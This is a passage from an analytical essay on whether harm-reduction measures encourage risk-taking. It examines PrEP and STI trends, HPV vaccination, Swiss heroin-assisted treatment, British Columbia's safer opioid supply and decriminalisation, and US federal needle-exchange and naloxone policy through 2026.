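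The Australian PrEPX study, published in 2019, shows how much testing frequency can affect the measured rise in sexually transmitted infections. It followed 2,981 PrEP users in Victoria, 1,378 of whom also had records from before they joined. In this group, infections rose from 69.5 to 98.4 per 100 people per year, an increase of 41%. Adjusting for how often participants were tested reduced the increase to 12% (confidence interval 2% to 23%).

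So most of the rise came from testing, but probably not all of it. Adjusting for testing could overcorrect, since a man who starts taking more risks may ask for more tests. About a quarter of participants accounted for three-quarters of the infections, while roughly half had none, so an average offset of 12% describes neither group well.

More testing also helps, because treatment ends an infection before the person passes it on. PrEP could therefore lead to more condomless sex without increasing other infections by much, if users keep going to the clinic.

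### Condom use and HIV across a community

Among gay and bisexual men with casual partners surveyed in Sydney and Melbourne, the share who used PrEP rose from 2% in 2013 to 24% in 2017, while the share who always used condoms fell from 46% to 31%. This is strong evidence that people relax one precaution when they have another, although condom use had been declining before PrEP.

In New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, new HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men fell by a quarter, from 295 in the year before a large PrEP programme began to 221 in the year after it had enrolled its first 3,700 people. Anyone predicting HIV rates from condom use alone would have expected a rise. HIV treatment was also expanding during those years and may explain some of the fall.

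The experience elsewhere was less encouraging. Trials had shown that PrEP could prevent HIV almost perfectly, yet infections plateaued after decades of progress around the time it was introduced. *Why Doesn't Clinical Efficacy Translate into Real-World Impact?* (Beheshti, Eilam and Huynh, 2025) examines this discrepancy. PrEP's own effect is hard to isolate because the people who choose to take it differ from those who don't. To isolate it, the economists use the fact that nearly all users are men who have sex with men.

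A plateau could mean that riskier behaviour cancelled the benefit, or that too few people at high risk were taking the drug. Suppose that PrEP users would otherwise account for 20% of new infections, and that PrEP cuts their risk by 86%. Total infections then fall by only 17%, which a worsening trend elsewhere could easily hide. The gain would also disappear if men who aren't on PrEP started to see condoms as old-fashioned and their infections rose by only about 22%. A trial like PROUD can't detect such a rise, because it measures only the people who enrol.

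### When protection changes sexual behaviour

The HPV vaccine appears to have changed behaviour very little, while HIV treatment in the 1990s and PrEP both seem to have made some people less careful. One likely reason is that people notice some protections much more than others. A girl gets her HPV injections at 12 or 13 and may not think about them again. Turiho, Muhwezi and colleagues (2015), in *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality*, found that vaccinated girls in western Uganda knew more about HPV than other girls but still knew little, and that vaccination did not predict how much sexual risk they thought they faced. Even in START, only 48% of the gay and bisexual men on immediate treatment believed after a year that suppressing the virus greatly reduced the chance of passing it on, so the rest had little reason to behave differently.

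For a safeguard to encourage risk, fear of the harm it prevents must also have been restraining people. Our Bodies Ourselves, an American women's health organisation, called the worry about the HPV vaccine slightly ridiculous, because girls who become sexually active are probably not thinking about cervical cancer, which they might get decades later. Worries about pregnancy or her parents might hold a teenager back, but the vaccine affects neither. Before 1996, by contrast, many gay men had watched friends die of AIDS and had started using condoms because of it.

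People are also more likely to drop a precaution they find unpleasant or tiresome when another can take its place. Many people find that condoms make sex less pleasurable or less intimate, and using them takes effort every time. People have much less reason to drop a precaution that has no such drawbacks.

These three conditions fit the overall pattern, but it is easy to find an explanation for three cases one already knows. They don't explain why early treatment changed the behaviour of heterosexual participants in START but not that of gay and bisexual men, who would seem to have had at least as much fear of HIV to begin with. The conditions are best used to judge where an offset is likely, not to predict its size.

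Sex also differs from most of the drug cases because the extra risk can fall on a partner. When a person with HIV uses a condom with an uninfected partner, it mainly protects the partner. If treatment left the person infectious and they stopped using condoms, the partner would bear nearly all of the harm. Modern treatment protects the partner directly, unless the person stops taking the drugs or wrongly believes that the virus is suppressed.

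PrEP protects its user from HIV, and thereby the user's later partners, but it doesn't protect any of them from gonorrhoea or syphilis. For those infections a partner's break-even point is zero, like a pedestrian's when drivers wear seat belts. Unlike pedestrians, partners can insist on a condom or say no, but how much this helps depends on what they know. Lampe and colleagues suggest that if people with HIV use condoms less, HIV-negative people may also use them less with partners whose status they don't know, some of whom will have HIV without knowing it or being treated for it.

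## Switzerland's four-pillar drug policy and British Columbia's safer supply

Most of the evidence so far is about whether people take more risks when something protects them. Opponents also worry that governments might stop enforcing drug laws once they hand out needles and open consumption rooms. Switzerland is a good place to check this because it expanded harm reduction in the 1990s and kept its drug bans. British Columbia, the Canadian province that includes Vancouver, went further. Its doctors prescribed take-home opioids from 2020, and in 2023 the province stopped arresting adults for carrying small amounts of drugs.

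### Zurich's open drug scenes

Around 1990, drug users and dealers gathered openly in several Swiss cities. The best-known scene, which Swissinfo describes as the largest in Europe at the time, was at Platzspitz, a park behind Zurich's main railway station. The police tolerated it without any formal rules until the city closed it at the end of 1991, according to *Assessing Drug Problems and Policies in Switzerland, 1998-2007* (Reuter and Schnoz, 2009), a study for the Swiss health office. The market then moved to nearby Letten. Reuter and Schnoz write that police had effectively closed Letten by the end of 1993, but *Estimating incidence trends in regular heroin use in 26 regions of Switzerland* (Nordt, Landolt and Stohler, 2009) dates the end of Zurich's last open scene to February 1995.

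In 1991 the Swiss federal government adopted a package of measures that no longer made abstinence the primary goal, according to the Federal Office of Public Health's *Drug policy in Switzerland*. The policy has four pillars: prevention, treatment, harm reduction and law enforcement. Police broke up the open drug markets while health services gave users somewhere else to go. Zurich introduced methadone treatment with few entry conditions in 1991, and in 1993 it set up a centre to send drug users from elsewhere back to their home communities. By 2003 seven Swiss towns had 13 consumption rooms between them.

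The structure of Swiss government made this easier to coordinate. The 26 cantons, roughly like states, are responsible for both prosecuting drug offenders and providing treatment, so a canton that wanted to clear a park could direct both the police and the clinics.

### What the police kept doing

Reuter and Schnoz report that police arrested 14,500 people for drug offences in 1990, 32,000 in 2000 and just over 34,000 in 2006. More than 80% of the charges were for possession. The Swiss police kept enforcing drug laws under harm reduction, but there was a large shift in arrests from heroin to cannabis.

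| Possession charges | 1996 | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | 24,062 | 36,216 | 34,138 |
| Heroin | 17,764 | 7,022 | 6,468 |
| Cocaine | 9,620 | 8,577 | 9,570 |

Heroin charges fell by 60% between 1996 and 2002. The number of people dependent on heroin fell much less, from an estimated 29,000 in 1994 to 23,000 in 2002, so charges per user roughly halved. Police may have gone easier on heroin users once the government treated them as patients, which would be a limited version of what opponents predict. Or users may have become harder to catch, because more of them were in treatment or injecting indoors.

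The timing suggests that harm reduction did not immediately weaken enforcement. *Low-threshold methadone treatment, heroin price, police activity and incidence of heroin use* (Nordt and Stohler, 2009) found that the number of heroin possession offences recorded by Zurich police rose after 1991 and peaked in 1997. Harm reduction also grew during those six years. The courts sent few people to prison for drug offences, and that number hardly changed between 1990 and 2006. Most people caught with cannabis only paid a fine.

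### Heroin-assisted treatment

The most controversial part of the policy was giving heroin to people addicted to it. Trials began in 1994, and 1,035 people took part. Clinics admitted people for whom other treatments, usually methadone, had failed. Each new patient had a medical examination, signed a detailed consent form and gave up their driving licence.

Staff prepared the heroin in a room that patients could not enter and then watched each patient inject it. Patients could inject up to three times a day, seven days a week, according to *The Swiss heroin trials*, an article in the BMJ. They could not take any narcotics home to inject. The clinics also provided extensive social and psychological support.

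Doses settled at 500 to 600 mg a day, with no sign that patients needed ever larger amounts. After 18 months, about two-thirds were still in treatment. Among them, the share who used illegal heroin every day had fallen from 81% to 6%, and the share with a job had risen from 14% to 32%. Police-recorded offences fell by more than half. In a summary for the Senate of Canada, Ambros Uchtenhagen, who led the research, reported that nobody had died of an overdose of the prescribed drugs.

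The International Narcotics Control Board, a UN body, was concerned about the trials, and at its suggestion the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a panel of outside experts. In *Report of the External Panel*, Ali, Auriacombe and colleagues (1999) agreed that the clinics had shown they could provide heroin safely. Their main criticism was that the trials lacked a proper control group. The researchers had planned to assign patients at random to heroin or to injected morphine or methadone, but struggled to recruit people for the other drugs. The panel therefore could not tell whether the heroin, the support or something else had caused patients to improve.

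As in the Anchorage needle-exchange trial, some patients may have joined at a low point and would have improved anyway. The figures for drug use and jobs also leave out the third of patients who quit, some of whom may have done badly. The figures for illegal heroin came from patients' own reports, because the researchers had no test to distinguish it from the clinics' heroin.

A smaller trial in Geneva did assign people at random, either to heroin treatment or to a six-month waiting list during which they could try other treatments. Ali and colleagues thought people had read too much into its favourable results, since the heroin patients also got far more support. When the people on the waiting list were offered heroin, only 38% accepted. Many of the others had done well on methadone in the meantime.

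That refusal bears on the worry that free heroin would attract many people. By 2006 the trials had become a permanent programme, but it still had no more than about 1,300 patients a year, around 5% of the people dependent on heroin. The admission rules partly explain the low number. Few places were empty, but experts saw no unmet demand. Reuter and Schnoz suggest that the clinics made heroin feel like medicine instead of recreation. Having to go to a clinic several times a day and inject in front of a nurse would put many people off.

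### New heroin users in Zurich

If harm reduction makes heroin seem safer or more acceptable, more people should start using it. Studies of needle exchanges and consumption sites could hardly test this prediction. In a 2006 Lancet paper, Carlos Nordt and Rudolf Stohler estimated how many people in the canton of Zurich had started using heroin regularly each year. The estimate was about 80 in 1975, 850 in 1990 and 150 in 2002, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Decline in Incidence of Heroin Use*. The number of new users therefore fell by 82% between 1990 and 2002, while harm reduction was expanding.

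People don't register when they start using heroin, so the researchers worked backwards from methadone records. They knew when 7,256 patients had begun using heroin regularly. Counting these patients by starting year would exaggerate the recent fall in new users, because many people who had started recently would not have entered treatment yet.

To correct for this, Nordt and Stohler estimated how long people usually took to enter treatment. About half did so within two years. If 75 people who started using heroin in 2002 had entered treatment by 2004, the corrected estimate of new users for 2002 would be about 150.

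Other people stop using heroin or die before they enter treatment. Nordt, Landolt and Stohler, in their later study of the whole country, assumed that 4% of users stop or die this way each year. If 44 people who started using heroin in 1977 entered treatment in 1997, the method implies that about 100 people started in 1977, because 0.96 to the power of 20 is about 0.44.

The method assumes that new users seek treatment as quickly as earlier ones did. If people who started around 2000 waited longer, perhaps because they smoked heroin instead of injecting it, the estimate for those years would be too low. But the true number could have stayed at 850 only if the method missed more than four-fifths of new users. Drug deaths across Switzerland also fell, from 350–400 a year in the early 1990s to 150–200 in the following decade. That fits a real decline in new users, although better treatment would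 also have reduced deaths.

Opponents had also predicted that the policy would keep people addicted for longer, and the evidence on this is less reassuring. In *Versorgung der Heroinabhängigen im Kanton Zürich*, a German-language summary of their data, Nordt and Stohler (2006) estimate that the canton had 6,200 people dependent on heroin at the end of 1991 and 6,400 at the end of 2004. The total began to fall only after 1996, by about 4% a year. The decline was slow partly because methadone and clean needles kept some of these people alive. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have quit without the policy.

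### Why fewer people started

Harm reduction is unlikely to have caused the turning point. New heroin use peaked in 1990, before methadone became easy to access and four years before the heroin trials. The street price of heroin in Zurich fell from 700 to 60 francs during the 1980s, which may have contributed to the earlier rise. But Nordt and Stohler found no close link between price, police activity and the number of new users.

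Comparing cantons within Switzerland is more informative. The German-speaking cantons were much more willing to accept needle exchange and injecting rooms than the French- and Italian-speaking ones. If these measures encouraged people to start using heroin, new use should have fallen more slowly in the German-speaking cantons. Nordt, Landolt and Stohler found that new use peaked and declined similarly in almost every canton, including those that never had an open drug scene.

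The records are more complete for some cantons than others, with a known starting date for only 16% of patients in French-speaking Geneva, compared with 90% in Italian-speaking Ticino. Even so, the similarity is evidence against a large effect in either direction. It supports neither the claim that harm reduction drew people into using heroin nor the claim that it reduced new use.

New heroin use also fell steeply in other countries, although Nordt and Stohler wrote in 2006 that only Zurich had seen the number of new users fall by a factor of four within a decade. *A multi-state model to estimate incidence of heroin use* estimates that new use in Spain fell sixfold, from about 1.5 new users per 1,000 people aged 10 to 44 in the late 1980s to 0.24 in 1998. In the United States, which treated heroin users much more harshly, the wave of new use had ended in the mid-1970s.

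This pattern suggests that heroin epidemics tend to decline on their own. One theory is that people introduce their friends to the drug until they run out of friends willing to try it. Another is that younger people see what heroin has done to older users and avoid it. Either would leave an ageing group of users with few newcomers, so the rising age of Swiss patients is a result of the decline and doesn't explain it.

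Nordt preferred to give harm reduction some credit. According to Swissinfo's *Heroin loses its attraction*, he told Swiss radio that people had come to see heroin use as an illness for doctors to treat, and the researchers argued that this had made heroin a "loser drug". On this account, harm reduction made heroin less appealing, contrary to the usual complaint that it "sends the wrong message". This change in image may have helped keep new use low, but similar declines elsewhere mean the fall can be explained without it.

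### What Swiss voters chose

Swiss voters chose to keep both harm reduction and the bans in several votes. They firmly rejected a return to a policy centred on abstinence in 1997, and a proposal that would have come close to legalising drugs in 1998. In November 2008, more than two-thirds approved a law that made the four pillars, including heroin-assisted treatment, permanent. That same month, they decisively rejected a proposal to relax the law on cannabis.

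These votes are good evidence that people can support harm reduction without wanting to lift a ban. Voters may have found this easier because the most visible problem had gone. In the early 1990s, 60 to 75% of Swiss residents named drugs as one of the country's five main problems, but from 1999 only 10 to 18% did.

The four pillars remain official policy, although the Federal Office of Public Health's *Perspectives on drug policy up to 2030* says they need to adapt to new patterns of drug use, above all for cannabis. The success with heroin is a poor guide to crack cocaine, which has no established substitute comparable to methadone. Synthetic opioids such as fentanyl could also make street drugs far more dangerous than Zurich's heroin was in 1990.

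### Take-home opioids in British Columbia

British Columbia, which had to deal with fentanyl from the start, introduced "safer supply" in March 2020. The policy let doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe pharmaceutical opioids to people at risk of overdose, so that patients would not depend on street drugs. The immediate reason was the pandemic, because people isolating at home could otherwise go into withdrawal. The province made the policy permanent in July 2021. By June 2023, 4,619 people were receiving these opioids, according to *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes* (2024).

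A patient could get up to 14 tablets of the strong painkiller hydromorphone and two capsules of slow-release morphine a day. The prescriber decided whether anyone had to watch the patient take them. On 31 January 2023, British Columbia stopped arresting adults for possessing up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs, including heroin, fentanyl and cocaine.

*Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2025) studied both changes using synthetic difference-in-differences. Like the synthetic-control study of the New York consumption sites, it used a weighted mix of places for comparison, in this case six other provinces. It measured opioid deaths and hospital admissions for opioid overdose. The figures below are changes per 100,000 people per quarter, relative to the period before either policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

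| Outcome | Safer supply alone | Safer supply and decriminalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | +1.66 (0.41 to 2.92) | +2.94 (1.51 to 4.37) |
| Deaths | +1.06 (−3.02 to 5.15) | +1.59 (−2.51 to 5.69) |

Compared with the end of 2019, admissions were therefore 33% higher under safer supply and 58% higher once the province had also decriminalised possession. The paper's summary reports "no change" in deaths, which claims too much. In late 2016 the province had 6.5 opioid deaths per 100,000 people in a quarter. Even with that high rate as the baseline, the interval for safer supply's effect on deaths runs from a fall of almost half to a rise of almost 80%.

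### Whether the policies caused the extra admissions

Only about 3% of the province's opioid users had ever received safer supply. If they accounted for 3% of admissions beforehand and nobody else was affected, they would have to be admitted 12 times as often to produce a 33% rise in total admissions. So if the policy caused the rise, most of the extra admissions must have been among other people.

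Nguyen and colleagues think diversion could explain this. Patients might sell their tablets or trade them for street drugs, and some of the buyers might be new to opioids. The small number of patients doesn't rule out diversion, because if all 4,619 had received the maximum, they would have had a total of about 65,000 hydromorphone tablets a day. But the study used totals for whole provinces, so it can't show whether the people in hospital had taken diverted tablets, fentanyl or something else.

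The pandemic is a more serious problem, because it began in the same month as safer supply. Admissions rose from 5.03 per 100,000 people at the end of 2019 to 8.73 in the third quarter of 2020, which seems quick for diverted tablets to have created many new users. Nguyen and colleagues controlled for the strictness of pandemic rules, but those rules might have affected the drug supply differently in British Columbia. Only one province adopted the policy and only six were available for comparison, so it is hard to separate the policy's effect from anything else that happened in British Columbia.

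The evidence against decriminalisation is weaker still. The extra rise in admissions after 2023 was barely significant, and no longer significant when the researchers left out Ontario and New Brunswick, which had run small safer-supply programmes. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that people may have become more willing to seek help once they no longer feared arrest, which would raise admissions by itself.

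A later study in the Canadian Medical Association Journal followed deaths until March 2025. According to *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026), an article on a local website, deaths during the pilot were 19% below their earlier trend in British Columbia and 25% below it in Ontario, which had not changed its law. Both estimates were compatible with no change. Decriminalisation therefore does not seem to have raised or lowered deaths much.

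People who received safer supply may still have benefited. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Slaunwhite and others, which matched recipients with similar people who had not received it and found that recipients were less likely to overdose or die. Doctors may have chosen patients who were more likely to do well, and matching can only partly correct for this. But the two studies need not conflict, because a programme can protect its patients while diverted tablets harm other people.

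### What the province reversed

British Columbia did relax its drug laws, but this is weak evidence that harm reduction leads to weaker restrictions. Vancouver's supervised site had been open for almost 20 years by then, and the province presented decriminalisation as a health measure in its own right. The change was also temporary, as the province made public drug use illegal again in May 2024 and let the whole pilot expire on 31 January 2026. The health minister, Josie Osborne, said the pilot "hasn't delivered the results that we hoped for", according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026).

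The pilot reduced police activity. Recorded possession incidents fell 39% below their earlier trend, then rose 68% after the ban on public use returned. But drug users in Vancouver reported more police seizures of their drugs during the pilot's first year, according to Simon Fraser University's *Reports of drug seizures by police rose during first year of decriminalization* (2026). Police chiefs said public drug use had noticeably increased, but nobody had systematically counted it.

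Safer supply also became stricter. From 30 December 2025, most patients had to take each dose in front of a pharmacist or another health worker, according to *What Ending Safe Supply Would Change in B.C* (2026). Exceptions included stable patients in remote communities. On 24 November 2026, a newly elected Conservative government ordered three ministers to end the programme. The premier also told the health minister to move money to prevention and recovery, as Gamage (2026) reports in *BC Shouldn't Pit Harm Reduction Against Treatment, Doctor Says*.

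### Supplying a drug and protecting a user

Clean needles and naloxone protect people from some of the dangers of drugs they obtain themselves, and neither produces a high. A prescribed opioid is itself a drug that other people may want, so it can create new users without changing anyone's beliefs about risk.

Whether take-home supply does more good than harm depends on who ends up taking the drug. Suppose a dose of street fentanyl carries a risk of 10 and a hydromorphone tablet a risk of 1, and a programme hands out 1,000 tablets. If 900 of them replace fentanyl, the total risk falls by 8,100. If people who would not otherwise have used opioids take the other 100, that adds only 100, so the programme looks like a clear success.

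An extra 800 doses of fentanyl would cancel the remaining benefit. But one teenager who started with diverted tablets and went on to take fentanyl twice a day would reach that number in 400 days. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many people move on to stronger drugs, which is very hard to measure. An outreach organisation in Victoria says its workers saw diverted tablets reach teenagers, some of whom went on to fentanyl. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

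Supervised doses largely remove the problem, because the patient leaves with nothing to sell. Uchtenhagen reported no leakage to the illegal market from the Swiss trials. But some patients will not or cannot attend for every dose. In British Columbia, enrolment fell from a peak of about 5,000 to 3,409 in December 2025. Most of that decline came before the new rule took effect. Claire Rattée, then a Conservative critic of the programme and now deputy premier, took the decline as a sign that many patients had been selling their tablets. Jess Wilder, an addiction doctor in Nanaimo, said that patients were becoming unstable without the medication and that some pharmacies lacked the staff to supervise doses. Both could be right about different patients, and the enrolment figures do not measure how many of those who left went back to fentanyl.

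## Why the objection persisted in drug policy

British Columbia tried decriminalisation for three years and dropped it when the results disappointed the provincial government. American federal policy on needle exchange has followed the evidence much less closely. Congress restricted funding for exchanges in 1988, when hardly anyone had studied whether they encourage drug use, and kept the restriction after the federal government concluded that they do not.

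### Federal decisions from 1988 to 2016

By the late 1990s the law let the health secretary lift the funding ban if needle exchanges prevented the spread of HIV and did not encourage drug use. In April 1998 the secretary, Donna Shalala, announced that research had shown both. The Clinton administration kept the ban anyway and left cities and states to pay for their own programmes. Within weeks the House of Representatives voted for a ban with no exceptions.

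This is hard to explain if the dispute was mainly about data. Congress had passed a law allowing the funding once a specific finding was made, yet the ban stayed in place after that finding. Some members may not have believed the finding, and Packham's later criticisms of the early research suggest they had some grounds for doubt. But members with doubts could have asked for a better study, and the House bill would instead have banned the funding whatever any study found.

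Congress lifted the ban in 2009, restored it two years later and loosened it in 2016, the year after the HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana. From then on, federal money could pay for an exchange's staff and running costs but not for needles, according to Roll Call's *Syringe services in limbo under Trump, risking hepatitis C progress* (2026). This rule does little to prevent extra drug use, because an exchange that saves money on wages can spend it on needles. It makes more sense if legislators were troubled by the government itself handing out needles.

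Naloxone met similar resistance. In April 2016 Maine's governor, Paul LePage, vetoed a bill to let pharmacists supply it without a prescription. He argued that the drug only extends lives until the next overdose, and that having it at hand makes heroin use feel normal and safe. Only the second argument is about risk compensation, since the first could be made against any treatment that keeps a drug user alive. The legislature overrode the veto.

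The two Pennsylvania legislators who spoke of opioid parties were making LePage's second argument. Such parties may well have happened, but they are evidence of an effect of naloxone only if the guests would otherwise have stayed at home or taken less, and an anecdote can't establish that.

### The 2025 executive order and the rules under it

The White House's July 2025 order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), is mostly about homelessness. Its main clause on harm reduction covers discretionary grants from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the main federal funder of addiction services. These grants must support "evidence-based programs" and must not fund programmes with inadequate outcomes, which under the order include harm reduction that only facilitates drug use. The order does not ban states, cities or charities from running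 needle exchanges with their own money.

A separate clause covers organisations that receive federal housing or homelessness aid. If they run a consumption site, knowingly distribute drug paraphernalia or allow illegal drug use on their property, the attorney general must review whether they are breaking federal law and bring charges or lawsuits "in appropriate cases". The housing department can freeze their aid.

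The order raised fears that all harm reduction would lose federal money, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The July 2025 Executive Order and the State of Harm Reduction* (2025). Five days after the order, a letter from SAMHSA (2025) listed what grants could still pay for. SAMHSA (2026) tightened the list the following April.

| Item | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naloxone | Allowed | Allowed |
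| Condoms, HIV test kits and help getting PrEP | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fentanyl test strips for people who use drugs | Allowed | Barred |
| Syringes for illegal drugs, and pipes | Barred | Barred |
| Hotlines that keep people company while they take drugs | Not mentioned | Barred |

The bans in the April letter apply to all money from the federal health department, not only SAMHSA's. Roll Call reports that the administration also barred the use of grants to pay people who hand out syringes, which Congress had allowed since 2016. A group of senators said this defied Congress's intent. Minnesota's health department told its grantees that it had no money to keep supporting exchanges while it waited for federal decisions. In a June 2026 document, the administration repeated its commitment to reducing hepatitis C, which spreads mostly through drug injection, and said it was ending support for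 syringe services.

The ban on test strips shows how little the rules depend on measured changes in behaviour. After mass overdoses in Baltimore in 2025, laboratories found that the drugs contained a benzodiazepine, which naloxone doesn't counteract. A local group made strips to detect it (Maucione, 2026, *A Federal Policy Is Complicating How Organizations Battle the Opioid Crisis*). Federal officials say that test strips enable drug use. A clean result might reassure someone who would otherwise have thrown the drugs away, but a positive result could persuade someone to throw away drugs they would otherwise have taken. The April letter contains no evidence for either effect.

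The government seems to be separating items that help someone take drugs, such as syringes, from those used only after something has gone wrong, such as naloxone. If it were cutting whatever seemed most likely to encourage risk, naloxone would be an obvious candidate, because it removes more of the fear of dying than a clean needle does. PrEP would be another, since there is better evidence that it changes behaviour. But the 2025 letter lists naloxone and a similar drug among the "most effective life-saving tools" against overdose, and says they have been wrongly lumped in with an "ideological concept of harm reduction".

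Consumption sites are on the wrong side of that line. At the start of 2026, the United States had three officially recognised sites, two in New York and one in Providence, Rhode Island. On 16 November, the Justice Department warned Burlington, Vermont, that its planned pilot site would violate federal law (WAMC, *DOJ warns Burlington overdose prevention center violates federal law*, 2026). As of 4 December, the city still intended to open it despite the threat of penalties (Goldstein, *Despite Federal Warning, Burlington Plans to Proceed With Overdose-Prevention Center*, 2026).

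### Moral opposition

The objection may have persisted partly because many opponents think drug use is wrong whatever its effects. Robert MacCoun, the psychologist who helped devise the total-harm formula, asks audiences about an imaginary drug called Rhapsodol. It gives half an hour of beautiful imagery and love for all living creatures, then wears off completely. People can take it at most once a day, and it works only if they keep still. Even in Berkeley, California, some people always object to it.

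MacCoun's *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* (2012) reports three surveys on how common such views are and what predicts them. In the first, interviewers telephoned 1,050 Californians in 2004 and asked each about one risky activity: whether the government should try to stop people from doing it, and whether the government should make it safer.

| Activity | In favour of trying to stop it | In favour of making it safer | Safety measure |
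|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin use | 85% | 50% | Clean needles |
| Smoking | 72% | 65% | Less harmful tobacco |
| Teenage sex | 53% | 64% | Free condoms |
| Skateboarding | 23% | 86% | Parks with safety equipment |

At least 35% of the people asked about heroin must have favoured both policies, since one had 85% support and the other 50%. So much of the public, like Swiss voters, saw no conflict between discouraging heroin and supplying clean needles. But opinion on the needles was polarised, with at least a quarter strongly in favour and at least a quarter strongly against.

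The second survey asked 993 Californians whether words such as "immoral", "disgusting", "common" and "harmless" described an activity. People who called it immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous were more likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer, and calling it disgusting best predicted this preference. Calling it harmless made no difference after controlling for the other ratings. MacCoun concludes that opposition to harm reduction comes from moral outrage and has little to do with managing risk.

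The data support a weaker conclusion. All four ratings predicted support for stopping the activity, but none significantly predicted opposition to making it safer. Outraged people wanted the activity to end, but they didn't necessarily object to the safeguard. "Dangerous" is also an odd measure of outrage, because someone who thinks only about consequences would use the word too. None of the ratings covered whether the safeguard would lead more people to take up the activity, so the survey can't show how many opponents sincerely believed it would.

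In *Anything that looks like smoking is bad*, Wylie, Sharma and Gantman (2022) provide more direct evidence from four studies with 1,090 participants. They asked about smoking, risky sex and gun ownership, which people on both the left and the right condemn. The more strongly people opposed an activity on moral grounds, the less they supported making it safer. But for guns and risky sex, people who thought the activity was more harmful were more likely to support a safeguard.

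Participants in the last of the four studies said whether the activity would still be wrong if it did no harm. Those who said it would tended to oppose safeguards. Others said it would then be acceptable, and they could support a safeguard while disapproving of the activity as it is now. Evidence could therefore persuade some opponents but not others.

People may also find it hard to give credit for a lesser wrong. *Psychology research identifying a bias against harm* summarises seven experiments by Geiser, Silver and Small with 6,075 American adults. When participants considered a minor offence and then a serious one, they condemned the serious one more. They distinguished less between the two when the serious offence came first. Supporters of needle exchange usually argue in this second order, asking people to think about injecting with a shared needle and then with a clean one.

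None of this is unique to conservatives. MacCoun's third survey covered 58 public-policy students at Berkeley, nearly all of them liberal. Half were asked about heroin, and they preferred needle exchange to trying to stop its use. The other half were asked about female genital cutting and an Italian doctor's proposal to replace it with a prick that draws a drop or two of blood under anaesthetic, and they preferred trying to stop the practice altogether. Critics had said the doctor's proposal "tacitly approved" of cutting, much as opponents of needle exchange say that giving out free needles condones heroin use.

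The students had good reason to treat the cases differently, because parents impose cutting on children who can't refuse. The sample is also tiny. But the example makes it hard to dismiss moral objections to harm reduction as mere prejudice, since most people would probably share the students' objection.

### Signals of approval

Other opponents worry about the message a programme sends. Researchers could partly test this by asking teenagers what they think of heroin before and after an exchange opens, in places with and without one. The closest evidence in the drug cases is the comparison between Swiss cantons, which showed no sign that harm reduction attracted people to heroin.

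The studies by Wylie and colleagues give the worry some support, though the researchers present their finding as good news. In Scientific American's *Changing Perceptions about Harm Can Temper Moral Outrage*, Wylie and Gantman write that making an activity safer can make it more morally acceptable to people who object only to the harm. An opponent of harm reduction could reply that if disapproval keeps some people from trying heroin, a safeguard that softens disapproval weakens a deterrent, even if the government still says heroin is illegal.

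This effect is partly self-limiting, because people whose disapproval depends on harm should relax only as far as they think the danger has fallen. It becomes a problem if they overestimate the safeguard, for example by assuming that a clean needle also prevents overdoses. Wylie and colleagues asked people to imagine a harmless activity, but did not test whether a real programme changes anyone's view of drug use.

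### Disorder near a site

A third group of opponents cares mainly about disorder in the streets. The 2025 order partly reflects this concern, since it tells several departments to consider favouring places that enforce bans on public drug use and urban camping. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to End Crime and Disorder* (2025), presents the order as a way to "restore order to American cities".

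Local opposition matters to politicians. Gongora and Rhoads surveyed 35 state legislators in New England for *Assessing the Policy Attitudes of State Legislators Toward Overdose Prevention Centers* (2026), and 80% named community opposition as a barrier to opening a consumption site. About half said they would support a site only if a community or client advisory board had helped to plan it. The sample is small, so these figures are only a rough guide. Neighbours had a more formal role in Canada, where the federal health department required public consultation before a site could open (Pijl et al., 2025, *Harm Reduction Journal*).

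Health studies can't settle this objection, because the benefit goes to clients while any disorder affects the neighbours. A shopkeeper could accept that a site prevents deaths and still oppose it. Gongora and Rhoads call such fears reasonable but possibly misinformed, and say that research has not linked sites to more crime or public injecting. That research is reassuring about large effects, but neighbours are entitled to ask for better evidence, because the estimates of spending near the New York sites were very imprecise.

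Some local opponents are worried about addiction rather than disorder. Allen (2026) reports in *Community Opposes Safe Injection Sites, Despite Leading Candidate's Support* that residents and faith leaders in Washington, D.C., said they feared the sites would do more harm than good in the fight against addiction. This is a claim about drug use that studies can test.

### Distrust of researchers, and findings of real offsets

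Some opponents doubt the research because they think advocates produce it, and they can find grounds for this. Gongora and Rhoads say their results may help "inform policy advocacy efforts". Pijl and colleagues write that research has clearly demonstrated the public-health value of consumption sites, but a review of reviews rated the certainty of that evidence as low or very low. Opponents' research has the same problem. For example, an Alberta government agency evaluated the government's own closure of the Red Deer site.

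Distrust of researchers is a reason to check their methods, and such checks revealed the weaknesses on both sides. But nearly everyone who studies drug policy has a view about it, so ignoring studies on those grounds would rule out almost all the research.

Other opponents can cite findings of actual harm. Packham estimated that opioid deaths rose after needle exchanges opened, and Doleac and Mukherjee estimated that emergency visits rose after naloxone laws. These studies gave opponents a respectable empirical case, at least until others examined them closely. But the White House was already complaining in 1992 that free needles encourage drug use, decades before either study came out. The studies may have helped the objection persist among people who follow the research, but they can't explain why it persisted through the 1990s. The 2025 order doesn't cite them or any other research on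 the question.

### How supporters received unwelcome results

Supporters have sometimes judged favourable evidence less strictly than unfavourable evidence. Researchers presented Kerr and colleagues' study of Vancouver's consumption site and the first study of HPV vaccination and sexual health as reassuring, although neither could rule out a sizeable harm. Supporters rightly raised selection effects when needle exchange users in Montreal had higher rates of HIV, but McKenna overlooked them when exchange users were more likely to enter treatment.

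Doleac and Mukherjee's 2018 naloxone paper got a much rougher reception. Many public-health researchers reacted angrily, and some called it irresponsible. Their alarm is understandable, because a legislator could use the paper to block a drug that saves lives. Doleac and Mukherjee also invited some of the criticism by putting "moral hazard" in the title and the weak Midwest finding in the abstract.

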